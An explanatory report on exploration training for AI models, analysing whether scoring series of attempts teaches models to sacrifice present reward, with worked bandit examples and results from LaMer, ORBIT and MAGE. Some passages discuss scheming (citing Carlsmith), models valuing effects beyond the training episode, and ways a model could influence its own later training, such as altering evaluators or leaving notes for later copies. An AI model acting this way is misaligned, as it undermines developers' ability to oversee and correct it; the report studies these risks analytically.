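# Does training AI models to explore teach them to give up present reward for future payoff?

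## Episodes, trials and what counts as valuing the future

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model acts, and the training process scores the result with a number called the reward. The process then updates the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) to make high-scoring actions more likely. Most reinforcement learning scores each attempt at a task separately. Exploration training scores a series of attempts together, so an early attempt spent gathering information can be rewarded for improving later ones.

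Suppose a model has three attempts at a maze it has never seen, always from the same starting square, and remembers its earlier attempts. It earns 1 point for reaching the target and loses 0.04 for every step. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used the same values in its mazes. While looking around on its first attempt, the model sees the target at the end of a long corridor. It also sees a side passage that might be a shorter way from the start, though not from where the model now stands. Reaching the target ends the attempt. If the model first spends ten steps looking into the side passage, it loses 0.4 points, and what it learns could help only in attempts two and three.

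A model that takes the detour gives up reward now for reward later. If training taught it to do that, what did it learn, and would it also give up reward for a payoff that comes after the third attempt?

A turn is one observation and the action that follows it. An episode is one run at a task, from start to finish. A trial is a series of episodes on the same task, during which the model remembers the earlier ones; Duan and colleagues wiped their agent's memory between trials. The policy is the rule that turns what the model has seen into probabilities for its next action. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on trials of up to three episodes. Their policy has the form $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, H)$, where θ is the model's weights, *a* is the action, *s* is the present state of the task, and *H* is a record of the earlier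 episodes and the model's written reflections on them. Within a trial, θ stays fixed while *H* changes, so the model can carry what it learns about a particular task from one episode to the next only through *H*.

Researchers call this kind of training over many tasks meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) because it involves learning at two speeds. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) describes a slow outer loop that changes the weights across many tasks and produces a fast inner loop, which adapts to one task within one trial. Papers differ in how they use "trial" and "episode." *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), which describes an agent called AdA, uses "trial" for a single attempt and "episode" for the whole series.

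The set-ups also differ in when a trial ends, which affects the maze story. Duan and colleagues gave their agent a fixed number of runs at each maze, so a shorter route found early was useful in later runs. Jiang and colleagues ended the trial at the first success, so a model that is about to succeed gains nothing from finding a better route for next time. Early information helps in their set-up by making an attempt succeed that would otherwise fail again.

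### Two meanings of "episode"

Whether training on episodes teaches a model to care about nothing after the episode depends on what "episode" means. Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two meanings in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models might perform well in training in order to gain power later. The *intuitive* episode is whatever natural-seeming unit the developers have chosen to give reward at the end of, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized* episode is the span of time after an action over which training actively punishes the model for failing to optimize. Consequences beyond that span don't affect the updates, so training doesn't punish the model for ignoring them.

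If training runs from the first of January to the first of July, no update can respond to anything that happens more than six months after an action. The period that updates do respond to may be far shorter, and finding it means looking at how the updates work. Calling some stretch of time an "episode" doesn't settle the question. Carlsmith gives a test case in which an agent chooses each day between 1 point for itself and 10 points for the next day's agent, and the developers call each day an episode. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) that Carlsmith cites, simple agents under basic policy-gradient training (the family of methods that Jiang and colleagues also use) learned to take the 1 point. Some agents under a different algorithm, Q-learning, learned to give the 10 points away, even though that algorithm ignored reward on later days.

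This report uses *trained horizon* for the span of later reward that can reinforce an action during training, which is nearly the same as Carlsmith's incentivized episode. In the maze, the trained horizon depends on the scoring rule. If training scores each attempt separately, the detour in attempt one only loses points, because other actions get the credit for the savings in attempts two and three. If training scores the whole trial, the detour gets credit for those savings too. All three attempts then form one incentivized episode, even though the model returns to the same starting square each time and each run is still called an episode. Jiang and colleagues set the strength of this link with a cross-episode discount factor. Its default is 0.6, so reward in attempt two counts at 0.6 towards an action in attempt one, and reward in attempt three counts at 0.36. The horizon for any action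 is the rest of the trial, which for a step in attempt three is just the rest of that attempt.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on models that pursue whatever gets their behaviour reinforced, defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current one. This definition agrees with Carlsmith's on the maze. It is more convenient for language models, where the transcript is the obvious unit but often the wrong one. If a model does some work and then earns a separate reward for honestly confessing its mistakes, the work and the confession are two episodes. If the output of several transcripts determines one reward, they form a single episode.

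A borderline case is an overseer who rewards an action today for its predicted effects next month. The model may well learn to act for the sake of those effects, but Carlsmith still places them outside the incentivized episode, because the update responds to a forecast and the effects haven't happened yet. The incentivized episode limits which consequences can reinforce an action, but not what the resulting model aims at. In Carlsmith's example, a model earns reward for gold coins collected within ten minutes. The goals "get coins in the next ten minutes" and "get coins over all time" could earn the same reward, so training could produce either one.

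### Four futures

The question of whether a model "cares about the future" is too vague to test, so here a model "cares" about a later effect if it gives up some reward when doing so brings about that effect, and keeps the reward when it doesn't. The effect could occur in any of four places, and a present action must have some way to affect what happens in each.

The nearest future rewards are those in later turns of the same episode. An action can affect those turns through the context, which is the text the model reads before each turn, and through the environment. For example, a door that the model opens on turn 3 is still open on turn 8. Exploration training adds nothing new here, because ordinary reinforcement learning over a multi-turn episode already credits an action with rewards that arrive some turns later.

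The maze returns to its starting state between attempts at the same task, so exploration in one attempt helps later ones mostly through the model's memory. Duan and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries a set of internal numbers from step to step, and kept those numbers when an episode ended. In the language-model version, the memory is text. Jiang and colleagues prompted the model to write a reflection on a failed attempt, and reinforced that reflection only with the reward of the next attempt.

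As its designers intend it, exploration training does not reward effects on later tasks or other users, because each new trial starts with a new maze and an empty memory. Deployed systems often have routes for such effects that the maze lacks. Redwood Research mentions memory banks and context shared by several running copies of a model. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, an essay on how far a reward-pursuing model's interests might extend, points to codebases on which many copies work. Users are another route, since they remember a model's advice and may come back wanting something different because of it.

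Later training is the most remote, and actions affect it by way of the weights. Every scored action changes the weights a little, whether or not the model's reasoning plays any part in that. A model could also act to change its own later training. The essay on on-episode and beyond-episode pursuit lists some ways, including altering an evaluator's behaviour, shifting the mix of tasks and leaving clues for later episodes. Such attempts use up actions and risk a penalty from a monitor, so they tend to lower the present score even when they succeed. Developers are also part of this route, since they use what they observe to decide which model to retrain and which to release.

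When a trial has three attempts, the first two of these futures lie inside the trained horizon. A model shows *valuation beyond the horizon* if it gives up reward for the sake of later users or later training. Even reliably taking the detour in the first attempt is not evidence of such valuation.

### Three things training could leave behind

Say that training has worked and the model takes the detour when it should. At least three different dispositions would produce that behaviour.

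The model might calculate whether to explore by estimating how many attempts remain and what a shorter route would save in each, then comparing the total with what it would give up by looking. The expected saving is the *value of information*, which is the expected gain in later reward from what an action reveals. As the remaining attempts run out, the value of exploring the side passage falls to zero and the detours stop.

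The agent might instead have learned a habit of exploring in unfamiliar mazes and on first attempts, without estimating how much future remains. Throughout training, an unfamiliar maze meant that several attempts were still to come, so responding to that cue worked about as well as the calculation would have. Agents can learn to explore even without credit from later episodes. Those in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) learned to explore among options with unknown payouts even though training used a cross-episode discount factor of zero.

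The remaining candidate is an open-ended concern for later payoff. The model gives weight to the later effects of its actions and doesn't treat the end of the trial as a cutoff. During training, later payoff came only from attempts two and three.

The table sets out what each disposition predicts about the detour, for a model that knows how many attempts it has.

| Disposition | Last of three attempts | Only one attempt allowed | Effects after the trial |
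|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | No detour | No detour | Gives up nothing for them |
| Habit of exploring early | Usually no detour, since the maze is familiar by now | Detour | Gives up nothing for their sake, though some may follow by accident |
| Open-ended concern | No detour, unless the findings can reach a later task or user | No detour, with the same exception | Gives up reward for them wherever a route exists |

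The left-hand prediction can't distinguish between the rows, because a model that explores in attempt one and heads straight for the target in attempt three fits all of them. Changing the number of attempts separates habit from calculation, and the best test is a trial with only one attempt. To separate calculation from open-ended concern, an experimenter has to give the model a way to affect what happens after the trial, and make using it reduce reward within the trial. Otherwise even a model that cares about the future, however far ahead, has no reason to behave differently from one that doesn't.

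*Final-attempt behaviour*, what a model does when no later attempt can use what it learns, also needs careful interpretation. A model that has failed twice and still doesn't know where the target is will search on its third and last attempt because searching is the best way to score. A better test is whether the model gives something up to get information that cannot help in the turns that remain. The model must also know that the attempt is its last. AdA received the number of attempts, from one to six during training, as part of its input. A model without that input might take a detour on the last attempt because it reasonably but mistakenly expects another.

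An agent that can't remember a maze has good reason to keep exploring it, so what looks like a habit of exploring may be poor memory. The agent that Duan and colleagues trained on two episodes per maze needed an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, but it occasionally forgot where the target was and explored again. *METTA* (2026), which proposes a new memory design for such agents, compares paths from episodes 1, 2, 5 and 10 of the same trial. For two older designs, the paths overlapped heavily both halfway through training and at its end, as if the agents were starting over each time. For one of the two, the paper points to limited memory across episodes.

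Seeking information for its use also differs from seeking it for its own sake. A model that seeks information only for its use will give up reward only for information that some later action can exploit. If it seeks information for its own sake, it will keep giving up reward even when no such action is left, as it might after training that added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states.

Models with different dispositions can all earn high reward in training, so high reward doesn't show which disposition a model has. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a similar three-way disagreement about reinforcement learning in general. Some researchers expect it to produce models that pursue reward itself, others expect a collection of context-dependent patterns, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each camp can point out that the kind of model it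 expects would score well in training. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that motives that look the same in training can lead to radically different results in deployment.

Real models may also mix the three. Redwood Research expects impure motives to be the normal case, and argues that a small weight on long-term goals could matter a good deal when a model can act on them with almost no loss of reward. In the maze, such a model would not take a ten-step detour to help the next user, but would leave them a map if doing so didn't reduce its reward.

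## Why scoring a series of attempts rewards early sacrifice

The maze is too complicated to calculate exactly, so this example uses a smaller problem with two options. Option A always pays 0.5. Option B either always pays 1, with probability 0.4, or always pays 0, with probability 0.6. The model can use these odds when choosing, but only trying B shows which kind of B it has.

With a single attempt, the model should take A. B's average reward is 0.4, which is 0.1 less than A's, and the model has no later attempt in which to use what it learns about B.

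With two attempts, the model can try B first and use the result to choose its second action. If B yields 1, which happens with probability 0.4, the model takes B again and gets another 1. If B yields 0, the model switches to A and gets 0.5. The second attempt is therefore worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the whole trial is worth 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1. Taking A twice is worth 1.0, so trying B first loses 0.1 on the first attempt and gains 0.2 on the second.

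B still pays only 0.4 on average the first time. The gain comes from using the result of the first attempt to choose the second. A model that chose B both times regardless of the result would earn 0.8 on average. Choosing A first and B second would earn 0.9, because the model would see B's result too late to use it.

A cross-episode discount factor γ shrinks the later gain but not the immediate loss. Trying B first is then worth 0.4 + 0.7γ, against 0.5 + 0.5γ for staying with A, so it is better only when γ is above 0.5. At 0.6, the default that Jiang and colleagues use, trying B first is only slightly better, at 0.82 against 0.80. A third attempt would let the model use the information twice, and the threshold for γ would fall to about 0.37.

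Without discounting, the sums depend on how many attempts remain:

| Attempts left after this one | Cost of trying B now | Later gain | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The cost is the same in every row. Only the later gain changes, and on the last attempt it is zero.

### Treating belief as part of the state

The general version of this calculation is called *Bayes-adaptive* planning. An ordinary planner tracks the state of the world, such as its position in a maze. A Bayes-adaptive planner also tracks its belief about which task it is facing, and it treats changes in that belief as effects of its actions.

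In the example, the belief *b* is the probability that B is the good kind. It starts at 0.4. Trying B moves it to 1 or to 0, while taking A leaves it where it was. Write $V_k(b)$ for the most reward the model can expect with *k* attempts left. Without discounting,

$$V_k(b) = \max_a \Big( \mathbb{E}[r \mid b, a] + \mathbb{E}[V_{k-1}(b') \mid b, a] \Big), \qquad V_0(b) = 0,$$

where *r* is the immediate reward of action *a* and *b′* is the belief after it. The value of information is the difference between the expected future value with the new belief and the future value with the old one. With one attempt still to come, a model that knows B is good can expect 1, while a model that knows B is bad, or doesn't know, can expect 0.5 from A. The value of trying B first is therefore (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) − 0.5 = 0.2, as before.

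On the last attempt, the future value $V_0$ is zero for every belief, so changing the belief cannot raise it. $V_0$ is zero because the objective stops counting reward when the trial ends. If the designers added a bonus for ending the trial well informed, $V_0$ would depend on *b*, and trying B on the last attempt could be worthwhile.

If a model starts out believing that B has probability *b* of being good, trying B is worthwhile when *b* is above 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of attempts left. The threshold is one half with one attempt, a third with two and a quarter with three. A model that gives B a 30% chance of being good should therefore try it at the start of a three-attempt trial but not at the start of a two-attempt trial. Because the best policy depends on both the belief and the number of attempts left, a model that can't tell how many remain can't be optimal across trials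 of different lengths.

Duan and colleagues trace the idea to A. A. Feldbaum's 1960 theory of *dual control*, in which a controller has to manage both a system and its own estimate of that system. Feldbaum pointed out that dynamic programming (working backwards from the last step, as the formula above does) could in principle find the solution but was usually impractical. The two-option problem has only three possible beliefs, while an unfamiliar maze has an enormous number because each possible layout needs its own probability.

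In exploration training, nobody writes down a belief or calculates its value. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of this line of work, describes the Bayes-optimal balance as an implicit goal, because an agent has to explore quickly in the early episodes to score well over several. According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a network trained this way mimics the Bayes-optimal policy if training has converged to its optimum. In practice, training often doesn't reach that optimum. Even when it does, the result only describes what the network does on tasks like those in training, not what computation inside the network produces that behaviour.

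### From calculation to learned behaviour

Two groups published the method within weeks of each other in late 2016. Duan and colleagues tested their version, RL², on *multi-armed bandits*, which are like the two-option example but with more options (or "arms") and random payoffs. They compared it with hand-designed strategies, including the Gittins index, a rule that is Bayes-optimal for an endless series of pulls with discounting. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, RL² averaged 6.7 points and the Gittins rule 6.6. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² averaged 438.9 and the Gittins rule 463.7. The researchers then trained the same network to imitate the Gittins rule, and it matched the rule's performance. The network could evidently carry out the better strategy, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning used to train it.

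A second test used small random worlds with ten states and five actions, where each action affects the next step. When the agent had 10 episodes in each world, RL² beat every hand-designed method, scoring 156.2 points against 150.2 for the next best. At 100 episodes, the best hand-designed method was ahead, with 1,973.9 points against 1,913.7. Duan and colleagues suggest that RL² did better in short trials because it exploited sooner. Each world has 140 unknown quantities, too many to estimate in ten episodes, so an agent trained for ten episodes does better to use what it has already learned than to keep exploring. This fits the prediction that information is worth less when fewer episodes remain, but a comparison between training conditions can't show that any single agent adjusts its behavior to the number of episodes left.

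Neither test isolates sacrifice, because an agent can learn a lot by taking whatever currently looks best. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) built a task in which the agent must give up a known amount of expected reward to get useful information. The task has eleven arms and lasts five pulls. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount identifies the arm that gives 5, so 0.2, for instance, means arm two. On the first pull, the eleventh arm gives 0.55 on average and any other arm gives 1.4, so choosing the eleventh gives up 0.85. The agent can then get 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an expected total of 20.55. Searching through the ordinary arms one by one would give an average total of 11.

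The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once and then stayed with the arm that paid 5, so reinforcement learning on the total reward did train it to sacrifice immediate reward. The result is less informative about how the agent decides. The network received the current time step as an input, so it could have worked out how many pulls were left. But the eleventh arm was the informative one in every task, and all its information came from the first pull, so a simple rule of starting with that arm would produce the same choices as a full calculation of the value of information.

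### How training can fail to find the sacrifice

A model gets the higher total only if it uses what it finds out, which an untrained model doesn't do. Suppose a partly trained model tries B first, then acts on the result with probability *q* and otherwise takes A. Its expected total is 0.9 + 0.2*q*, which exceeds the 1.0 from taking A twice only if *q* is above one half. If *q* is below one half, training makes the model less likely to try B. The model then gets less practice at using the result, so *q* has little chance to rise.

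Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, demonstrated this trap in a bandit with 100 pulls. One arm always gave a reward of 0.5. The others averaged 0 across tasks, but the best of them usually gave more than 0.5. In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the sure arm, earning exactly 50 points. When they lowered the sure arm's reward to 0, so that exploring no longer required a sacrifice, RL² scored well. In a maze whose reward locations more often gave penalties than positive rewards, all five RL² runs produced an agent that only turned in place.

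The remedy was to train two policies. One tries to score in the current episode. The other explores and is rewarded for how well the first policy scores afterwards, so its own poor score doesn't count against it. When combined after training, the two policies averaged 127.7 points on the bandit with the sure arm, compared with 56.1 for RL².

Norman and Clune also suggest that the success of AdA, an agent that adapts to new tasks within a few attempts, might depend on tasks that don't require sacrificing reward. AdA's developers noted that it always maximized its return in the current episode. Much exploration requires no sacrifice, such as searching for a target when there is no better option. An agent can become very good at this kind of exploration without ever learning to give up reward for information.

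### Three objectives for language models

Language models have an advantage over the networks of 2016 because they can already make some use of information in their context before this training begins. Three recent methods train them on trials of up to three episodes. The methods differ mainly in how much a poor first attempt lowers the trial's total score.

LaMer, the method of Jiang and colleagues, gives each action a return of

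$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}.$$

Here *n* is the episode number, counted from zero, *t* is the step within that episode, and *N* is the number of episodes. $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from step *t* to the end of episode *n*, and $g_0^{(m)}$ is the full score of a later episode *m*.

Since a LaMer trial ends at the first success, exploring can increase the expected return only when success is uncertain. Suppose a straightforward attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, failing teaches the model nothing, and the cross-episode discount factor is 0.6. Ignoring the smaller discount for each step, two such attempts have an expected return of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 0.43. Spending the whole first attempt exploring does better if it raises the chance of success on the second above 0.71. With a cross-episode factor of 0.9, that threshold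 falls to 0.54. Jiang and colleagues therefore use the factor to control exploration, and the best setting varied between the environments they tried.

ORBIT, described by Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, is simpler. It runs three episodes whether or not the model has already succeeded, and the reward is the number of successes, with no discount between episodes. Only completion counts, not the games' own scores, so finishing faster earns nothing extra. A first attempt spent entirely on gathering information gives up at most one success and can gain up to two. The prompt states that the model will face the same task over several episodes and should use what it learned in the earlier ones.

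Lin and colleagues describe the goal as low *regret*, the gap between the reward an agent earns and the reward it would have earned if it had known the task from the start. In the two-option problem, a model that knew which kind of B it had would average 0.7 per attempt, or 1.4 over two. Taking A twice has a regret of 0.4, and trying B first has a regret of 0.3. Exploring lowers the regret but doesn't remove it, because the model still has to give up some reward to find out which kind of B it has.

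In the third method, the reward is for improvement. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, give each episode the difference between its score and the score of the episode before:

$$\mathcal{R}_n = R(\tau_n) - R(\tau_{n-1}), \qquad R(\tau_0) = 0,$$

where $R(\tau_n)$ is the score of episode *n*, now counted from one. A success scores 10 and a failure −10, apart from small penalties for invalid actions and long answers. The stated objective is to maximize the sum of these differences. Over three episodes, that sum is

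$$R(\tau_1) + [R(\tau_2) - R(\tau_1)] + [R(\tau_3) - R(\tau_2)] = R(\tau_3).$$

The first two scores cancel, so failing early doesn't count against the model, however badly it fails. If the bad kind of B in the two-option problem gave a reward of −100 instead of 0, trying B first would be a terrible plan for a model scored on its total. It would still be the best plan for a model scored only on the second attempt, because the expected second score is 0.7 after trying B and 0.5 after taking A. Norman and Clune point out a similar danger in their own method, whose exploring policy doesn't avoid negative rewards. Their example is a robot cook that tries a new recipe in someone's home and makes mistakes that endanger people, even though it receives a penalty for them.

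But Yang and colleagues don't train on the plain sum. The return for each action includes a cross-episode factor of 0.6, and with that factor the scores no longer cancel. If the later differences enter as they do in LaMer, on which Yang and colleagues model their formula, an action in the first episode has a return of

$$R(\tau_1) + 0.6\,[R(\tau_2) - R(\tau_1)] + 0.36\,[R(\tau_3) - R(\tau_2)] = 0.4\,R(\tau_1) + 0.24\,R(\tau_2) + 0.36\,R(\tau_3),$$

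leaving out the discount for each step. As printed, the formula is recursive: each later episode contributes its own return, which already includes the episodes after it. The weights then become 0.4, −0.12 and 0.72. On either reading the first score keeps a weight of 0.4. Failing instead of succeeding on the first attempt loses 20 points of score and therefore 8 points of return. Yang and colleagues write that their policy has no incentive to maximize reward in the first two episodes, which is true of the summed objective but not of this return. Early failure is cheap in MAGE, but it isn't free.

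The two-option problem shows how much the choice of objective matters. The table applies each method's weights to a trial of two attempts and leaves out the other differences between the methods, such as LaMer's rule for ending a trial.

| Objective for an action in the first attempt | Weight on first score | Weight on second score | Take A first | Try B first | Gain from trying B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
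| Total score (Lin and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Discounted total (Jiang and colleagues) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Discounted improvement (Yang and colleagues) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Undiscounted improvement (Yang and colleagues) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The middle two rows give the second attempt the same weight, but the weight on the first falls from 0.1 to 0.04. A model trained on improvement could therefore learn to make larger sacrifices than one trained on a discounted total without valuing future reward any more, because it has learned that present reward counts for less at the start of a trial.

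### One update, step by step

All three methods change the model through a policy gradient. After a batch of trials, the update raises the probability of each action that came with a better result than usual and lowers the probability of each action that came with a worse one. The change for a single action is proportional to

$$A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h),$$

where *h* is everything the model had seen when it acted, the gradient is the direction in the weights θ that makes action *a* more likely, and *A* is the *advantage*, a number that measures how much better the result was than a baseline.

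Lin and colleagues run the same task four times and use the average total as the baseline. One of their training games is a version of blackjack in which the model has to work out what the deck contains. Suppose that in one of the four trials the model takes an extra card in the first hand to see more of the deck, although the card will probably lose it the hand. It loses that hand but wins the next two. In the other three trials, the model plays the first hand normally.

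| Trial | First hand | Second hand | Third hand | Successes | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra card | Loss | Win | Win | 2 | +1 |
| Normal play | Loss | Loss | Win | 1 | 0 |
| Normal play | Loss | Loss | Loss | 0 | −1 |
| Normal play | Win | Loss | Loss | 1 | 0 |

Every action in the first trial gets an advantage of +1, including taking the card that lost the first hand. Suppose the model had a 20% chance of taking that card, and a single number, the log-odds, controls the choice. The first trial pushes the log-odds up by 0.8 (the advantage times the 80% chance of not taking the card). The third trial adds another 0.2 by making normal play less likely. When these updates are averaged over four trials and applied with a step size of 1, the log-odds rise by 0.25 and the chance of taking the card goes from 20% to about 24%.

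If training had scored each hand separately, the first hands would have earned 0, 0, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.25. Taking the extra card would have had an advantage of −0.25, and its probability would have fallen to about 19%. The model's play was the same in both cases, but only scoring the whole series counts the two later wins in the advantage that multiplies the gradient for taking that card.

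One batch can also reinforce actions that did nothing useful. If the model had taken a pointless risk in the third hand of the first trial and won anyway, that risk would also have received +1, partly because the model had won the second hand. Over many trials the credit from earlier hands averages out, because nothing the model does in the third hand can change them, but the risk still lowers its average reward in the third hand. The per-action return that Jiang and colleagues use removes this noise by giving an action in the third attempt credit only for that attempt.

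Training does not credit a trial's actions with reward earned after the trial ends. The trial's total is complete once the third episode ends, and the next trial's total multiplies only the gradients of its own actions. Suppose the model somehow left a note during the blackjack trial, and a later copy read it and won a hand it would otherwise have lost. Training would reinforce what the later copy did, including reading the note, but not the writing of it. If that copy were playing one of the other three trials in the same group, the note would even lower its writer's advantage by 0.25, because the extra success would raise the group average by that amount.

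This conclusion assumes that the training algorithm uses only the trial's own rewards. Algorithms that pass value estimates from one state to the next can behave differently, as some of the Q-learning agents in Krueger's experiments did.

The zero on the last attempt may never affect an update either. If every training trial of the A and B problem has two attempts, the habit "try B if you haven't yet" earns the same 1.1 as the full calculation, so no gradient favours the calculation. Even if one trial in ten had a single attempt, the habit would earn only 0.01 points less per trial on average.

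## What language models trained over several attempts do

General-purpose language models were poor explorers in 2024. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems without training them for the task. In the harder version, one button paid off 60% of the time and the other four paid off 40% of the time. The prompt stated how many rounds the model would play. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 permanently stopped choosing the best button in more than 60% of its 500-round runs. Its results resembled those of a rule that always picks the option with the best average so far.

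Only one of the many combinations of model, prompt and sampling setting explored reliably. It used GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning, and a summary of each button's average payoff, which the researchers' software had calculated. The same set-up failed when a raw list of past rounds replaced the summary. Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that models might need further training to explore in more complicated settings, where nobody can prepare such a summary.

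Some newer models still have trouble learning from earlier attempts. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o on sequences of ten games that share a hidden regularity. In one sequence, the model has to find a number between 1 and 1,000, and the answer is always one of the same three numbers. Claude began the ninth game by halving the range, as it had in the first. This was reasonable, since nobody had told it that the games were related. But models also failed when the prompt hinted at a pattern. Gemini wrote that the previous nine answers had ranged from 1,461 to 2,278, and then guessed 5,365, the middle of the full range.

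All three models have since been replaced by newer ones, so these results don't describe the best systems of late 2026. Even GPT-5.2, released in 2025, did about as well on two unfamiliar games as a 14-billion-parameter model that Lin and colleagues had trained specifically to learn across attempts.

### Recovering from a failed attempt

The clearest effect of exploration training is that models recover from failure more often. Jiang and colleagues used their method, LaMer, to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three tasks: pushing boxes onto targets in the puzzle Sokoban, deducing where mines lie in MineSweeper, and buying a product that fits a description in Webshop, a simulated online shop. They compared LaMer with several ordinary reinforcement learning methods, of which GiGPO was the strongest. For each update, GiGPO ran 24 separate attempts per task, while LaMer ran eight trials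 of up to three attempts each. LaMer took about twice as long to train because the attempts in a trial have to run one after another.

| Task | Training | First attempt | Within two attempts | Within three attempts | Share of first-attempt failures solved on the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% | 17% |
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% | 3% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% | 40% |
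| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% | 6% |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% | 52% |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 5% |

The middle columns count a task as solved if any attempt so far has succeeded, so their figures cannot fall with more attempts. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the difference between the models more clearly. After failing a MineSweeper board once, the LaMer model solved it on the next try 40% of the time, and the GiGPO model 6%.

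Part of that gap exists because the GiGPO models in the table couldn't see their earlier attempts. Models without that memory often repeat their mistakes. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026), which applies cross-episode scoring to search agents, cites earlier findings that wrong answers can recur across independent samples. Jiang and colleagues therefore also gave the GiGPO models the earlier attempts and reflections. Success within three attempts rose to 47.9% on Sokoban and 60.4% on MineSweeper, and fell slightly to 74.0% on Webshop. LaMer was still ahead by 8, 14 and 15 points respectively, so most of its lead came from learning to use the memory.

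The form of the memory mattered too. Jiang and colleagues trained versions that carried over only the record of past moves, only the written reflection, or both:

| Task | With past moves only | With the reflection only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 34.8% | 56.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 69.5% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 89.3% | 92.8% | 89.1% |

The LaMer paper suggests that a reflection alone may give the model shorter, more focused guidance. On Sokoban, LaMer without reflections did worse than GiGPO with no memory, so scoring the whole trial was not enough there.

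A cross-episode discount factor of 0.6 gave the best success within three attempts on Sokoban and Webshop, while 0.9 was best on MineSweeper. Counting later reward more heavily therefore did not always improve training.

LaMer also outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on harder and somewhat different tasks. On the hardest boards Jiang and colleagues tried, it led by 10 points on Sokoban and 5 on MineSweeper. They also trained models on four kinds of household chore in a text-based simulator called ALFWorld and tested them on two other kinds. LaMer succeeded at 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and at 50.2% of tasks that involved placing two objects, compared with 36.0%.

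Lin and colleagues set a more demanding test of transfer for their method, ORBIT. They trained Qwen3-8B on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and blackjack, then tested it on mazes and on the code-breaking game Mastermind, neither of which had been part of training. ORBIT keeps going after a success, so these figures are for the third attempt alone:

| Game | Untrained model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | ORBIT |
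|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games made the model worse at third attempts in Mastermind than it was without training. On mazes, the same training produced most of the improvement, and ORBIT added ten points.

The highest scores are those Yang and colleagues report for MAGE, the method that rewards improvement from one attempt to the next. Starting from Qwen3-4B, MAGE scored 77.3% on Sokoban (GiGPO scored 71.9%), 91.4% on ALFWorld (88.3%), and 100% on Webshop (79.7%). At tic-tac-toe against a search program, it scored 67.2%, compared with 41.4% for GiGPO. At a simplified form of poker, both methods reached what Yang and colleagues give as the theoretical limit.

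Yang and colleagues also trained a LaMer model for comparison, and it did less well than Jiang and colleagues' results would suggest. It beat GiGPO on ALFWorld and tic-tac-toe but trailed it on Sokoban, Webshop and poker. The set-ups differ in several ways. For example, Yang and colleagues used the model's built-in thinking mode, which Jiang and colleagues turned off. Still, LaMer lost to ordinary reinforcement learning on two of the three tasks where it had originally won, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single table of results.

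### Gathering information and using it

A model can do better on later attempts because its early attempts gathered better information, or because it makes better use of the information it has. Only gathering better information could involve giving up reward, and success rates don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Mittal and colleagues found a way to separate them. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on single games and another on sequences of ten games, with the total over the sequence as its reward. On number guessing, the sequence-trained model averaged 5.78 points over ten games, the single-game model 3.36 and the untrained model 2.23. They then had one model play the first few games and gave the full record to the other, which played the rest.

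Using the sequence-trained model for the early games, while keeping the finishing model the same, raised the reward in the remaining games by 0.7% to 17.4%. Using it for the later games, with the same early record, raised that reward by 13% to 30%. When the handover came after only two games, better early play raised the reward by at most 4.4%, and better use of the record raised it by at least 25%. So on this task, training over a sequence mainly taught the model to use the record it already had. That may be specific to number guessing, where anyone who solves a game learns the answer along the way and doesn't need to look for it separately. In the other environments both skills improved, but which improved more varied.

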